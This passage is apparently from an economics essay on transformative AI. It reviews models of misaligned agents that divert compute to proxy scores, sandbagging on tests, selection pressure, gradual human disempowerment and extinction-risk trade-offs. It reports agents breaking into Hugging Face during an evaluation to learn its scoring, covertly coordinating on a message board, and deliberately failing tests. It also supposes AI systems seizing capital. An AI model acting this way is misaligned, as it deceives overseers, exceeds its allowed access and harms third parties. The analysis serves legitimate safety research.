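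It also leaves out any staff who move to safety work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post reads Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That would be the first kind of cost, a share of research effort, and could easily matter more than the training delay. In the thousandfold example, permanently moving 2% of research effort to safety delays the gain by 25 days.

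Rivals may also react to the six-week delay, either by using it to catch up or by pausing too. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which one company stops, moves its researchers to alignment and products, and resumes if no other company joins. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credible commitment by one company slows the others, so the effect on the whole industry could be many times the effect on the company that paused. A six-week delay that rivals learn of near the end is a weak test of this, and may be useful mainly as practice.

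Or the pause may not have delayed training at all. Another commenter asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, even an estimate of two days would be too high. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the company's training schedule.

The value of a delay depends on how fast safety research can go. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a full stop. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China, because he doubts anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, a 60-day wait gives safety researchers perhaps two more months before AI research is fully automated. Agents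 like Chen's could work through a long list of known failures in that time, but people would probably need much longer to agree on which failures are missing from the list.

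## What changes when AI is modelled as an agent with aims of its own?

The alignment costs worked out so far are based on the assumption that an AI system waits for people to check it and hides nothing. Standard growth models make a stronger assumption by treating AI as capital, which does whatever its owner assigns it to do.

In his 2025 essay on how economics training affects people's thinking about AI, Steven Byrnes argues that calling AGI "capital" hides the most important questions about it. By AGI he means a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that could found a company, run it and learn new skills, as an ambitious adult can. He says that people who have seen films about robots or read about colonialism ask what such a system would want, who would hold the hard power, and whether it would stay friendly as it grew stronger. He complains that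 economics students learn to class it with injection-moulding machines and stop asking these questions. They also learn that trade is better than isolation, he says, but a strong enough party can sometimes gain more by killing people and taking what they own than by trading with them.

One commenter replied that economists leave out AI coups because they don't expect AI to have the ability or the inclination, not because they confuse AI with a machine tool. That is probably true of many economists. But they then rely on a forecast about AI's aims, and their equations would give the same results if the forecast were wrong.

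### What economists know about unreliable agents

Economists use principal–agent theory to study workers who pursue their own ends. In this theory, one person, the principal, pays another, the agent, but can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent can use this advantage to earn extra pay, called agency rent, and the principal gets less than a perfectly reliable agent would deliver.

The economist Robin Hanson applied this theory to AI in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, an earlier essay than Byrnes's that responds to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano feared that AI systems would become so good at hitting measurable targets, such as profit or a low number of complaints, that people would lose any real influence over society's direction. Hanson replies that agency losses probably grow in proportion to the work done, so people whose agents produce twice as much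 would lose twice as much and still come out ahead. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and even then they typically find modest losses. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch hiring people to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child does worse when the candidates are cleverer.

This argument compares clever agents with less clever ones, all else equal. But Hanson also lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, and easy coordination between agents. AI could worsen several of these at once. An agent that does a year's research in a week leaves far more for its employer to check, and copies of one model may coordinate more easily than human strangers. The agents in the theory also operate under secure property rights, where they shirk or overcharge but never seize power.

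A more capable agent can also pretend to be less capable, which AI researchers call sandbagging. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) works out what a designer can do about it. The designer wants the AI's action to suit the circumstances, but the AI prefers an action that differs from the designer's ideal by some bias. The designer tests the AI and then decides which actions to permit. The AI can fail a test on purpose, but it can't pass one that is beyond its ability.

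If stronger systems are less biased, testing works as well as if the designer could see every system's ability and bias. The designer can reserve the widest permissions for systems that pass the hardest tests, and the most biased systems are too weak to qualify. If stronger systems are more biased, the designer would like to restrict them most, but strong systems can get a weak system's permissions by deliberately failing the test. Testing then achieves nothing, and the designer can do no better than permit every system the same actions.

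Hanson's conclusion therefore carries over to very capable agents if alignment improves with ability, but not if it worsens. Economic theory can't settle which will happen, because it depends on how developers train AI.

Bergemann and colleagues are more hopeful about groups of agents. A designer can reward an AI system without spending money, and can make the reward as large as they like. In their model, a designer can use such rewards to get agents to report honestly on one another. A weaker AI that is itself biased can also supervise a stronger one, if the designer gives it the right set of reward schedules to choose from. These schemes work only if the agent values the rewards on offer, so they would fail with one that had learned to set its own rewards or that wanted something the designer couldn't supply.

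### Useful work and the proxy score

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) puts misaligned agents into a model of a whole economy, with wages, prices and investment. Gabor Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

In the model, each firm hands its AI capacity to an AI agent, which uses an amount a for useful work and diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task. The unauthorised task earns a proxy score, an apparent achievement that the owner doesn't value. A software company's agent might spend computing power on passing tests without writing the software that the company needs. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses b to maximise

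m × Π(a) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

where Π(a) is the firm's profit, m is the fraction of income that people expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster, and ψ is the weight on the proxy score. The constant b₀ determines how quickly the reward for further diversion declines.

The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would be worth the same to it in either use. This is the first-order condition:

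m × Π′ = ψ/(b₀ + b)

Here Π′ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful AI. Suppose a firm has one unit of capacity, Π′ is always 2, ψ is 1 and b₀ is 0.1. If people expect to keep all their income, m is 1 and the condition becomes 2 = 1/(0.1 + b), so the agent diverts 0.4 units. If they expect to keep half, the left-hand side falls to 1 and the agent diverts 0.9 units. Useful capacity drops from 0.6 to 0.1, although the agent's aims haven't changed.

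A misaligned agent may also do no harm. In this example, it would divert nothing if useful work earned at least 10 per unit and people expected to keep all their income. It would hold back only because it cares about profit, which Pinter suggests it might do because the firm's revenue pays for its computing power. An agent that cared only about the proxy score would divert everything.

### How prices and shared risk affect diversion

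In Pinter's main model, Π′ rises when agents throughout the economy divert more capacity. Workers then have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful AI becomes more profitable because it is scarcer and labour is cheaper. Pinter calls this restraint on diversion "price discipline".

The restraint can be fairly strong. In one of the paper's examples, output is a^0.2 and Π′ is 0.2 × a^(−0.8), so halving useful capacity, a, raises Π′ by 74%. Π′ would rise by 59% even if wages stayed the same, so most of the restraint comes from scarcity. The rest comes from a 13% fall in workers' pay.

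The restraint remains as AI takes over more tasks. In another example, the share of tasks that need labour falls from 65% to 55% while AI capacity stays fixed. Wages fall by 11%, but the share of AI capacity diverted falls from 11.4% to 6.6% because useful AI work earns more.

Shared risk works in the opposite direction. Diversion by any agent makes a common disaster more likely, perhaps because it damages computer systems that many firms use. If X is total diversion, the probability of disaster is

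q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ measures how dangerous each unit of diversion is. If a disaster destroys a fraction d of income, then m = 1 − d × q. More diversion lowers m, which makes profit less valuable to every agent but leaves the proxy score as attractive as before. Agents therefore divert still more.

This feedback can give one economy several possible outcomes. In Pinter's illustration, ψ is 0.023, b₀ is 0.1, ξ is 5 and a disaster destroys 99% of income. Output would be 1 if agents diverted nothing.

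| AI capacity diverted | Probability of disaster | Income people expect to keep | Output before any disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 0.99 |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 0.92 |
| 87% | 99% | 2% | 0.66 |

Each row is an equilibrium, in which agents who expect that much diversion choose exactly that much. The middle one is fragile, because a small change in expectations leads to a larger change in diversion. The other two are robust, so the same technology and agents could produce either a fairly productive economy or a ruined one. The good outcome also disappears if ψ rises from 0.023 to above about 0.027, so a small increase in misalignment could lead to a very large increase in diversion.

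The example depends on the disaster being extreme. If a disaster destroyed 20% of income instead of 99%, only one equilibrium would remain, with agents diverting about 1.5% of their capacity. The feedback would also disappear if disaster reduced the proxy score as much as it reduced profit. An agent that needed working computers to keep earning its score might therefore be more careful than Pinter assumes, though an agent that gets its reward today for passing a test would not have this reason to be careful.

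Pinter mostly assumes that each agent is too small to affect wages or risk, which is questionable when thousands of firms may rent AI from the same few developers. In an extension, one controller directs the AI of many firms. The controller considers that useful AI raises the wages these firms pay, which encourages diversion, and that diversion endangers the income of all these firms, which discourages it. Centralising control can therefore increase or reduce diversion.

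### Investment and verification

When the economy has a single industry, firms invest too much in AI. Each owner calculates the return on extra capacity at the current wage and level of risk. But when they all expand, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more. This makes disaster more likely, which encourages agents to divert even more, and people bear the added risk. In one of Pinter's examples, firms install one unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people.

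With two industries, firms can invest too little in one of them. Suppose a final product needs both software and devices, and agents divert 61% of the AI capacity in software but only 0.25% in devices. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, which draws some of the diverted software capacity back into useful work. Total diversion falls, even though agents divert part of the device makers' new capacity.

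A tax on AI capacity would then help in software but do harm in devices. Pinter finds that a small tax on both raises welfare in all 27 versions of the example. Whether more AI in devices can reduce total diversion depends partly on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two goods. In this example, it can't when σ is 3.5 or more, because buyers switch to devices too easily for the price of software to rise much.

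Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to earn a proxy score by cheating. This lowers ψ, but more verification alone may not make people better off. When every firm verifies more, agents do more useful work, firms compete for workers and wages rise. Useful AI then earns less than each owner had expected, and some of the diversion returns. Owners would buy too much verification if there were no risk of a common disaster, but when that risk exists, one firm's verification also protects everyone else, so owners may buy too much or too little.

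Pinter gets a clearer result when firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification. Useful output stays almost the same, because better control makes up for the smaller capacity, while diversion and risk both fall. Alignment then requires firms to install less AI capacity, and people are better off when they do.

### Parameters supplied by AI models

Nobody has measured ψ across an economy, so Pinter asked AI models to estimate it. Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each gave three assessments of an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. They estimated how strongly agents would value the proxy score, how likely a common disaster would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would remain afterwards.

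Their central answers imply a single equilibrium, in which agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and the probability of disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Feedback from shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. The models' less favourable scenarios look much worse. In two of the 36, the probability of disaster is about 68% and 83% respectively. Pinter could also produce three equilibria by combining values within the ranges one model gave.

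These numbers show how the equations behave with moderate inputs, but they are not evidence that diversion is low. As Pinter acknowledges, the low diversion is largely an input, because the AI models supplied it. It is odd to rely on AI systems to estimate how misaligned AI systems are. The twelve answers are also far from independent, because they came from four models that were probably trained on much of the same text.

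Even if the estimates were right, diversion on this scale would matter much more for control than for speed. In the earlier example, where efficiency rises a thousandfold in 3.4 years, AI researchers who diverted 5% of their effort would delay the gain by about two months. A forecaster could ignore a delay that short, but if the agents spent the diverted effort breaking into other companies' computers, the people in charge would have to deal with it.

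### When selection shapes the aims

Pinter treats the agents' aims as given. Other economists let competition change them, in much the way that natural selection changes a species.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models machines that produce both consumer goods and more machines, with each machine copying its software on to the machines it makes. The efficient machine makes exactly one replacement for itself and devotes the rest of its output to consumer goods. A copying error might produce software that makes slightly more machines and slightly fewer goods. If buyers understood the software perfectly, they would pay less for machines running it, firms would give those machines less electricity, and the machines would die out.

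But suppose buyers see only a noisy measure of how many copies a machine made, with errors of up to 10% in either direction and small errors more likely than large ones. Suppose they destroy all the copies made by any machine whose measurement falls outside the normal range. A machine that makes 5% too many copies is detected 12.5% of the time, so its descendants dwindle. One that makes 1% too many is detected only 0.5% of the time, so its descendants grow in number by about 0.5% each generation. Ely and Szentes prove that, unless AI is perfectly transparent, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

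Better monitoring doesn't change this result, because a small enough deviation is still advantageous. But the proof requires small deviations to be much harder to detect than large ones. If every monitoring error within 10% were equally likely, even a 1% excess would be detected 5% of the time, and the invading machines in this example would die out.

A bigger assumption is that machines copy themselves without anyone choosing which software to copy. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply to a similar argument by Dan Hendrycks that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. They don't find it compelling as it stands, because some evolutionary processes are less Darwinian than others. Dog breeding, for example, also involves selection, but it mostly produces obedient animals. AI developers likewise still decide which models to train and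 copy. The analogy with breeding would weaken as AI systems took over the design of their successors.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) assumes that people have already lost control of everything except the agents' initial principles. In a simulation, 100 farms grow barley or hops, trade with one another to make beer, then send the beer to people or use it to expand. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, makes every decision by consulting the farm's constitution, a short list of principles. Farms that expand pass their constitution on to new farms, and the model revises each constitution after every round.

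At first, all the farms have the same constitution, which requires them to send people at least half of their beer. Generous farms expand more slowly, so selection works against them. Chassang therefore also tried constitutions that forbid trade with selfish farms, or with any farm that doesn't enforce the same rule on its own partners.

| Initial constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Total beer produced |
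|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Share, and refuse selfish partners | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Share, and refuse partners who don't enforce the rule | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 |

These are averages of ten runs, each lasting 100 rounds. Enforcement slowed the decline in sharing but didn't stop it. In the last 20 rounds, farms sent people only about 6% of their beer under all three constitutions. People got hardly more beer under the strictest constitution than under the milder form of enforcement, because farms refused so many useful trades.

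Chassang's equations explain the collapse. If enforcers give away half their beer and trade only with one another, while selfish farms keep everything, selfish farms expand faster once they exceed a third of the population. A few chance mutations can take them past that point, and enforcers have a much harder time coming back.

A more pragmatic constitution did better in the simulation. Its farms share and exclude others only while they are a large enough majority, and otherwise focus on surviving. This helps the principle survive but is less good for people, who receive nothing from these farms when the farms are in the minority. The speed of the decline should not be taken literally, since Chassang replaced 40% of the farms every round to speed up evolution and make the experiment cheaper.

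### How real agents behave

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits part of Pinter's model well. OpenAI's agents broke in while taking a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR's investigation in August concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored it. They used computing power to pursue a proxy, and the harm fell on another company.

Unlike Pinter's agents, the agents in the attack did not act separately. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The farms copy themselves, but Chassang notes that official reports don't suggest the agents did. The reports fit better with ideas spreading, as agents that had some success persuaded others to join them.

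If cheating can spread like this, tests of single agents may understate it. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an agent has a 40% chance of cheating if it sees another agent cheat and a 2% chance if it doesn't. If each agent could observe one other agent, chosen at random, cheating would settle at about 3%. If each could observe four, it would settle at about 32%. So a company could test its agents one at a time, find almost no cheating, and then see a lot of it when they worked together. In Pinter's model, this would mean that ψ rises with the diversion an agent sees around it. Diversion could then lead to more diversion without any disaster large enough to affect people's income.

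In its risk report, Anthropic claimed that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR reviewed the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In Pinter's terms, METR was more confident that ξ was small, meaning diverted capacity could do little damage, than that ψ was small.

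This matters because ξ will probably rise as AI becomes more capable, even if its aims stay the same. In the illustration with three equilibria, ξ was 5. If ξ were 1, there would be only one equilibrium, in which agents divert 1.5% of their capacity and the probability of disaster is 1.5%. If ξ were 10, there would also be only one, but agents would divert 95% of their capacity and disaster would be almost certain.

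More capable agents would also do more valuable work, which is Hanson's reason for optimism. If useful work were worth twice as much when ξ was 10, and the proxy score were worth no more than before, the economy could end up in an equilibrium with no diversion or in one where agents diverted 89% of their capacity, depending on how much diversion the agents expected from one another.

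## Do people keep control once their work is no longer needed?

In Pinter's model, people keep the profit from whatever their agents don't divert. Most growth models assume much more than this. They assume that people own all the machines, receive the income from them, have stable preferences, and live under a state that enforces property rights. In Restrepo's model, for example, nearly all income eventually goes to computing power, and human owners collect that income. If any of these assumptions failed, people could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions.

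### Who receives the income

Wages need not fall when labour's share of income approaches zero. If the share dropped from 60% to 0.6% while output grew a thousandfold, workers would earn ten times as much. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income near full automation is proportional to the product of two terms, one for the work still left to people and one for how productive the economy makes that work, so wages collapse only if human work disappears faster than its productivity rises.

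If wages do collapse, people will live on what they own. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel report who holds American publicly traded shares. The table combines their figures with some invented ones. Total income is 100, of which 60 is wages, and the four groups earn 10%, 25%, 45% and 20% of the wages. Each group receives capital income in proportion to its shares.

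| Group, by wealth | Share of stocks | Income today | Income without wages, same output | Growth in output that makes up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% | 28 | 54 | none needed |
| Next 9% | 39% | 31 | 39 | none needed |
| Next 40% | 6% | 29 | 6 | 5-fold |
| Bottom half | 1% | 12 | 1 | 12-fold |

An economy growing 27% a year, the faster rate in the earlier example of full automation, grows twelvefold in about ten years. But 42% of Americans own no stocks, and growth doesn't raise the capital income of someone who has no capital. Many people without stocks own a home, but Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is almost uniquely unsuited to benefit from automation. In a simulation in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation likewise raises total consumption, while low-skilled households with little wealth consume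 less.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that chips and robots will eventually earn almost all income, because AI software can run on any suitable hardware and so stops being scarce. A tax on the use of AI models would then raise very little. The paper also allows for capital that AI systems control themselves. Like foreign-owned capital, it would add to a country's output but not to its people's income. If AI systems controlled half of all capital, the growth needed in the last column would double.

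### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without a rebellion by AI or a sudden jump in its abilities. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and because these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers, who then spend their wages and so decide what gets produced. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers to spread it, which limits how much damage it can do.

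AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on people one job at a time. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and fear of this restrains rulers. A robotic army would remove that restraint.

Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one institution to correct another could make things worse. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job. People would then depend on the government for their income just as it stopped depending on their taxes. Meanwhile the companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

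Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

Wages would give little warning. In the paper's illustration, they rise for years and then collapse shortly before full automation. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) supports the initial rise. It estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, technology that lowered labour's share of income would raise wages.

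The historical part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is persuasive. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed an educated workforce and the countries became democracies about two generations later. It is less clear that governments would abandon people they no longer needed, because laws, habits and sympathy also protect people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in the scenario makes matters worse. In the scenario, society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas past technologies provoked movements, countermovements and conflict. He is probably right that people would resist. But strikes are most effective while employers still need workers, so resistance would have to come early, and a fast takeoff would leave little time for it. A country that restricted AI when its rivals did not might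 also fall behind them.

People don't need a job to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but they fear that AI systems would draft, interpret and carry out laws too complicated for voters or politicians to follow. People would then keep the legal right to decide but lose much of the practical ability to do so.

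Votes and purchases also measure control only if people's preferences are their own. Growth models usually take preferences as given, but an AI far more capable than its users might change what they want, much as parents can often change what a five-year-old wants by explaining the consequences or offering something new. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, sensibly doesn't count all deference to AI as harmful. Following a chatbot's advice on tax forms leaves a person's values intact. The concern is advice that distorts someone's picture of reality or leads to judgements that aren't authentically theirs.

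### Slow decisions and fast competitors

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that competition would push people out of decisions even if they wanted to keep making them. Suppose a company's AI takes ten days to prepare a project and a manager takes one day to approve it. Dropping the approval would save 9% of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, preparation takes a tenth of a day, and dropping the approval saves 91%. A rival that skips approval would then finish 11 projects for every one the company completes.

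Growiec and Prettner count management, politics and military command among the tasks that production requires. If people keep these tasks, the tasks limit growth, however much AI does elsewhere. A growth explosion therefore requires what they call an AI takeover, which includes cases where people hand over decisions voluntarily. They also expect any takeover to be irreversible, because AI would keep improving much faster than people.

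This conclusion is too strong, because rapid growth requires people to give up most decisions but not necessarily the important ones. Shareholders direct large companies without approving each transaction, and people could likewise set goals, budgets and limits while AI made the routine decisions. If the manager in the example checked one project in a hundred, the average project would take 0.11 days, and the rival would be only 10% faster instead of eleven times as fast. People would still need to know which decisions were important, and that their agents weren't diverting resources in the cases nobody checked.

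### The case that owners and voters keep control

Trammell and Patel worry mainly about inequality among people. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate without end, and they think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, capital and labour complemented each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated hammers, returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the hammers, this correction disappears, and nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started out rich, saved the most and invested for the long run.

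Their remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital. They think redistribution would be easier in some ways than today, because society would no longer need to reward hard work and because inherited wealth seems less deserved than wages. The main obstacle is that investors can move capital abroad. If capital earned 100% a year, they could have most of it in a low-tax country within about a year just by making their new investments there. An effective tax would therefore need international agreement.

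Trammell and Patel also think democracy could survive. In their view, people have real power if they are needed for production or are able to destroy things, and AI might give more people the ability to destroy. They give the example of a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him. They don't recommend blackmail, but they hope for a system in which people have enough power to demand a say and not enough to ruin the world. They compare this to people going to the gym once work no longer kept them fit.

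In a comment on the essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that an engineered virus endangers people much more than it endangers a government running on machines. If threatening to release one worked, such a government would have a reason to want fewer people. This seems right, and it makes the argument from destructive power the weakest part of Trammell and Patel's case.

Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that extreme inequality follows from the assumptions he criticises, but he considers them absurd. They require people to remain the main owners of capital, invest sensibly among far more capable minds, and live under a government that could collect taxes. He also argues that AI will have trouble doing business if it can't own property, but that if it can, AI systems told to maximise returns will end up with most of the capital, even if everyone respects human property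 rights.

Wealth has not always preserved power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that the English landed aristocracy started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats kept much of their land, but the new fortunes came from other kinds of capital.

A study of inequality can fairly assume aligned AI and working law, as long as it says so, and Trammell and Patel do say that they are exploring what follows from Piketty's model. But the assumption of alignment has to specify whose wishes the AI follows. Suppose a philanthropist endows a foundation to advance science, puts AI in charge because people might be less reliable, and tells it to reinvest the foundation's income for ever. The AI obeys and the courts enforce the founder's wishes, yet no living person receives or directs the income. Trammell and Patel expect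 foundations that spend slowly to hold a growing share of wealth.

### Growth without human owners

The earlier growth equation for a fully automated economy, v × B − δ, doesn't include who owns the capital. Suppose output per unit of capital (B) is still 0.4, yearly wear (δ) is still 5%, and people reinvest 60% of their income (v = 0.6). Their capital then grows by 19% a year. If AI-run foundations start with 1% of all capital and reinvest all their income (v = 1), their capital grows by 35% a year.

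| Year | Share of capital that people own | Growth of total output | Human consumption (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 19% | 1 |
| 20 | 89% | 21% | 32 |
| 40 | 39% | 29% | 1,050 |
| 60 | 5% | 34% | 34,000 |

Here people lose relative power even though their property is perfectly secure. Growth speeds up because owners who consume part of their income account for a shrinking share of the economy, so GDP figures would improve as people lost influence.

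The last column can't be taken literally, because no economy could grow this much on one planet without running short of something. *Redistributive Policies* suggests that a human economy and an AI economy sharing the Earth might come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. Even in a peaceful market, people with 5% of all income could buy only about 5% of the land if they and the foundations spent the same fraction of their income on it. They might struggle to afford a farm even if goods that need little land, such as entertainment, were unlimited.

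Suppose that in year 40 the AI systems ignore human property rights, take all the capital and reinvest everything. Output growth rises from 29% to 35%. Human consumption falls from 1,050 times today's level to whatever the new owners choose to provide, possibly nothing. The forecast of rapid growth still holds after people lose ownership, but predictions about human consumption, welfare and influence don't. Rapid growth might not happen either if the seizure led to a war that destroyed factories, or if people who feared losing their savings had stopped investing long before.

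Insecure ownership also affects how economists should measure welfare. They usually assume that consumption benefits people, but an AI system with its own aims could spend resources on them, and this would arguably count as consumption too. If people owned 5% of capital and AI systems spent the same fraction of their income as people did, total consumption would be 20 times human consumption. Putting this total into a human utility function would badly overstate how well people were living.

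### Who could control the capital

Supporting everyone would be cheap in a rich automated economy. If output grew a hundredfold and the population stayed the same, a tax of 1% of output would give each person today's average income. Making sure the payments continue would be harder.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control over capital they give people. Relying on philanthropy gives none. A universal basic income gives very little, because citizens get cash and can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares, so it can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives the shares to citizens directly, perhaps with limits on selling them. The proposal that gives people the most control also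 gives each citizen a kill switch, a device that can shut down or even destroy a particular piece of equipment.

Trammell and Ho admit that kill switches may sound cartoonish, but they include them to show what might replace the strike. People could switch off machines much as workers now withhold their labour. Legal ownership may not be enough, because shares are worth something only while courts and police enforce them. A government that could cancel a basic income could probably cancel the shares too. A kill switch would still work if the courts failed, unless the AI running the equipment had learned to disable it or to persuade its owner not to use it. Millions of switches on power stations would themselves be dangerous.

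People could use a basic income to buy shares, so it isn't obvious that the state should buy shares for them. Trammell and Ho's best reason for the state to do so is that widely spread control protects everyone, including those who would rather spend the money. If most people sold their shares to a few buyers, the remaining small owners would be less safe too.

### Evidence from states that need their citizens less

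A rentier state is a country that lives mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as evidence for their argument, because a government that doesn't need taxes can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and pay less attention to everyone else. *Resolving the automation paradox* offers Norway as a counterexample, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people to work. Its example suggests good institutions can survive a windfall if they exist before it arrives, which is a reason to set up funds like Norway's before wages collapse.

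Trammell and Ho make the more hopeful point that almost every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour employers don't value highly, including the elderly, the destitute and the disabled. Support for the elderly is weak evidence, because they vote in large numbers and most workers expect to be old one day. Support for people with lifelong disabilities is better evidence, since few taxpayers expect to need it. Still, working people pay for it and vote for it, often on behalf of relatives, and nobody knows whether it would last if there were hardly any workers left.

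Comparing each country before and after a resource discovery, or before and after machines replaced much of its army, would be more informative than comparing oil states with other countries. If governments reliably became less responsive after such changes, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' dependence argument. If voting rights and benefits held up across many cases, the argument would look much weaker. Even then the test would be incomplete, because every government so far has needed human officials and soldiers.

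Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Statisticians could add the share of government revenue that comes from wages. In the example with the foundations, people still own 89% of capital after 20 years and consume 32 times as much as at the start, so a government that watched only living standards would see no reason to act.

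## How do growth models that include catastrophe weigh it against growth?

A few economists have added to their growth models a chance that AI kills everyone. They ask how much of that risk a planner who cares about the whole population's welfare would accept in return for faster growth.

### A planner who can stop

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) assumes that using advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g but carries a probability δ of human extinction each year. A planner chooses T, the number of years to use it. People survive with probability e^(−δT), and if they do, their consumption rises from c₀ to c = c₀ × e^(gT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones also assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that consumption then stays at c forever.

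Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) < g, with v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c)

where u(c) is the welfare a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra welfare from one more unit. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth at a 1% risk, a year of use costs 6% of a year's consumption in expected loss of life and gains 10%, so the planner goes ahead. At a 2% risk the cost is 12%, and the planner never starts.

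As people get richer, the value of a year of life, v, rises. The planner stops when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 in the case with a 1% risk. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare approaches a ceiling. With today's consumption set to 1, v is 6 + ln c when γ is 1 and 7c − 1 when γ is 2.

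| γ | Years of use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones also considers a single gamble that either raises growth permanently from 2% to 10% or causes extinction. The planner accepts up to a 35% chance of extinction if γ is just above 1, but only 4.9% if γ is 2. With γ at 2, even immediate infinite consumption raises the acceptable chance only to 7.1%, because welfare has a ceiling.

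Longer lives raise the accepted risk much more than infinite wealth does. If AI sped up growth and also halved the yearly death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the planner with a γ of 2 would accept a 29% risk. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. With very little discounting of the future, the accepted risk for infinite consumption and longer lives is 91%.

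That last figure is a good reason not to treat the model as advice. The planner considers a 10% chance that everyone dies no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. The model also assumes that the planner must take the gamble now or never. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk, and *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause. After a coding error was corrected in August 2025, its results favour a pause under some settings.

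### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive anyway and that money can make it safer. If people spend a share s of their income on safety, the best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

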